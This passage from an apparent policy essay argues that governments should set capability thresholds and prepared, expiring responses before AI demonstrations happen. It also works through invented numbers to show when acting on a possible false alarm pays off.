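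Both objections are reasons to be suspicious of proposals written after the event, but they apply much less to a proposal that was ready beforehand. Congress, for example, had already been arguing about the contents of the oil spill law for fourteen years. For AI, forecasters on the LEAP panel named the European Union's powers under Article 93 of its AI Act as the earliest plausible route to a restriction. Legislators wrote those powers into the Act in 2024, with a start date of August 2026, so a regulator facing a dangerous model after that date won't need a new law.

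### Deciding before the news

A government can therefore do most of its planning before a demonstration happens, by stating which result would trigger which response and by drafting and costing the responses. The thresholds and responses in this table are only examples.

| Result | Response, prepared in advance | Review |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work | Sellers of synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders | After a year, using trials of how much AI helps novices |
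| AI finds a practical attack on widely used encryption | Banks and agencies start a rehearsed switch to other systems | Every three months until the switch is complete |
| AI proves a famous conjecture | Government staff repeat their tests of AI research ability, with no new rule | When the test results arrive |

The last row is there because many demonstrations deserve attention but not legislation. An AI's proof about prime numbers, for example, shows little about any particular danger, so the sensible response is to measure the abilities that are relevant to danger.

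Thresholds also have problems. If the wording is too narrow, an event can fail to meet it on a technicality, as the June directive failed to meet LEAP's definition. A threshold can also be set beyond what the tests can measure. METR's tests are already unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so a rule that took effect at 40 hours might never be triggered. And AI may become dangerous in a way that nobody listed. Officials should be free to act when no threshold has been met, but should then have to explain in writing what the list left out.

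Somebody also has to check whether AI has crossed a threshold, which requires permanent staff and a budget that doesn't depend on the news. People learned that o3 had matched the virologists only because researchers ran the test. In October 2026 OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim stronger than P ≠ NP. According to Raw Story, one of the first things the complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI was whether any encryption was now insecure. The company had checked and was "reasonably confident" that none was. A government with its own evaluators could have checked this independently.

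Evaluators should test models on a fixed schedule as well as after big announcements, or companies will in effect choose what evaluators look at. They should also report when a model falls short of a threshold people expected it to pass. Otherwise policymakers will tighten policy when models succeed without relaxing it when they fail.

When a demonstration makes new policy politically possible, officials should adopt only measures that have already been prepared. If nothing suitable is ready, they can still use the opportunity to fund the evaluators, since almost any later decision will depend on them. Every measure should expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, because Downs's observation that institutions outlive the excitement applies to mistakes as well as to good institutions.

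### What a false alarm costs

How sure does a government need to be before it acts? To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a demonstration suggests that AI could soon help criminals shut down hospitals and power grids. A prepared measure that requires extra testing and delays some releases would cost $2 billion over a year. If the danger is real, attacks during that year would do $50 billion of damage, and the measure would prevent 40% of it, or $20 billion.

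| | Danger is not real | Danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Ignore | Nothing | $50 billion |

In this example, the measure costs $2 billion and would reduce the damage from a real danger from $50 billion to $30 billion. Acting on a false alarm therefore wastes $2 billion, while ignoring a real danger forgoes a net saving of $18 billion. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the average cost in billions is 2 + 30p with the measure and 50p without it. Acting saves money on average when p is greater than the cost of the measure divided by the damage it would prevent, which here is 2/20, or 10%.

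This figure depends heavily on the quality of the measure. A hurried rule tailored to the last event might prevent only 10% of the damage. A rule that nobody repeals might cost $2 billion a year for five years, even though the danger would have appeared in the first year.

| Measure | Total cost | Damage prevented if the danger is real | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, expires after a year | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
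| Hurried, expires after a year | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
| Prepared, stays for five years | $10 billion | $20 billion | 50% |
| Hurried, stays for five years | $10 billion | $5 billion | Never |

A government can therefore act on much weaker evidence if it has prepared in advance and its measures have an expiry date. Without these, it may be right to ignore a warning that it should have been in a position to act on.

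The calculation also shows when a distorted forecast does harm. Suppose officials gave the danger a 4% chance before the demonstration, and the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 3. The justified estimate is then about 11%. If excitement pushes them to 30%, they have overreacted badly, but at either figure they should adopt the prepared one-year measure and reject the other three. If the justified estimate had been 7%, their excitement would have led them to adopt the measure by mistake, because the threshold for adopting it is 10%. An official who has worked out that threshold in advance can ask whether a calmer estimate would still exceed it, which is easier than determining the exact probability.

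At 11%, acting on the warning costs $5.3 billion on average, only slightly less than the $5.6 billion for ignoring it. If government staff could first find out for $50 million whether the danger is real, and officials acted only if it was, the average cost would fall to about $3.6 billion. Attacks could begin while officials wait for the result, but in this example testing first remains the best choice unless the delay allows more than about three quarters of the damage that the measure would have prevented. A real test will sometimes give the wrong answer, which reduces the advantage of testing. A government that has to recruit its testers after the demonstration may lose that advantage altogether.

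For the largest catastrophes, the same arithmetic can seem to justify almost any measure. If the possible loss is $50 trillion and a $2 billion measure would prevent 1% of it, the measure is worth its cost whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.4%. Whether the latest demonstration raised that probability from 3% to 5% doesn't affect the decision, since both are far above 0.4%. The estimate of how much of the loss the measure would prevent matters much more. If the measure would prevent only 0.001%, it would save at most $500 million and would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain.
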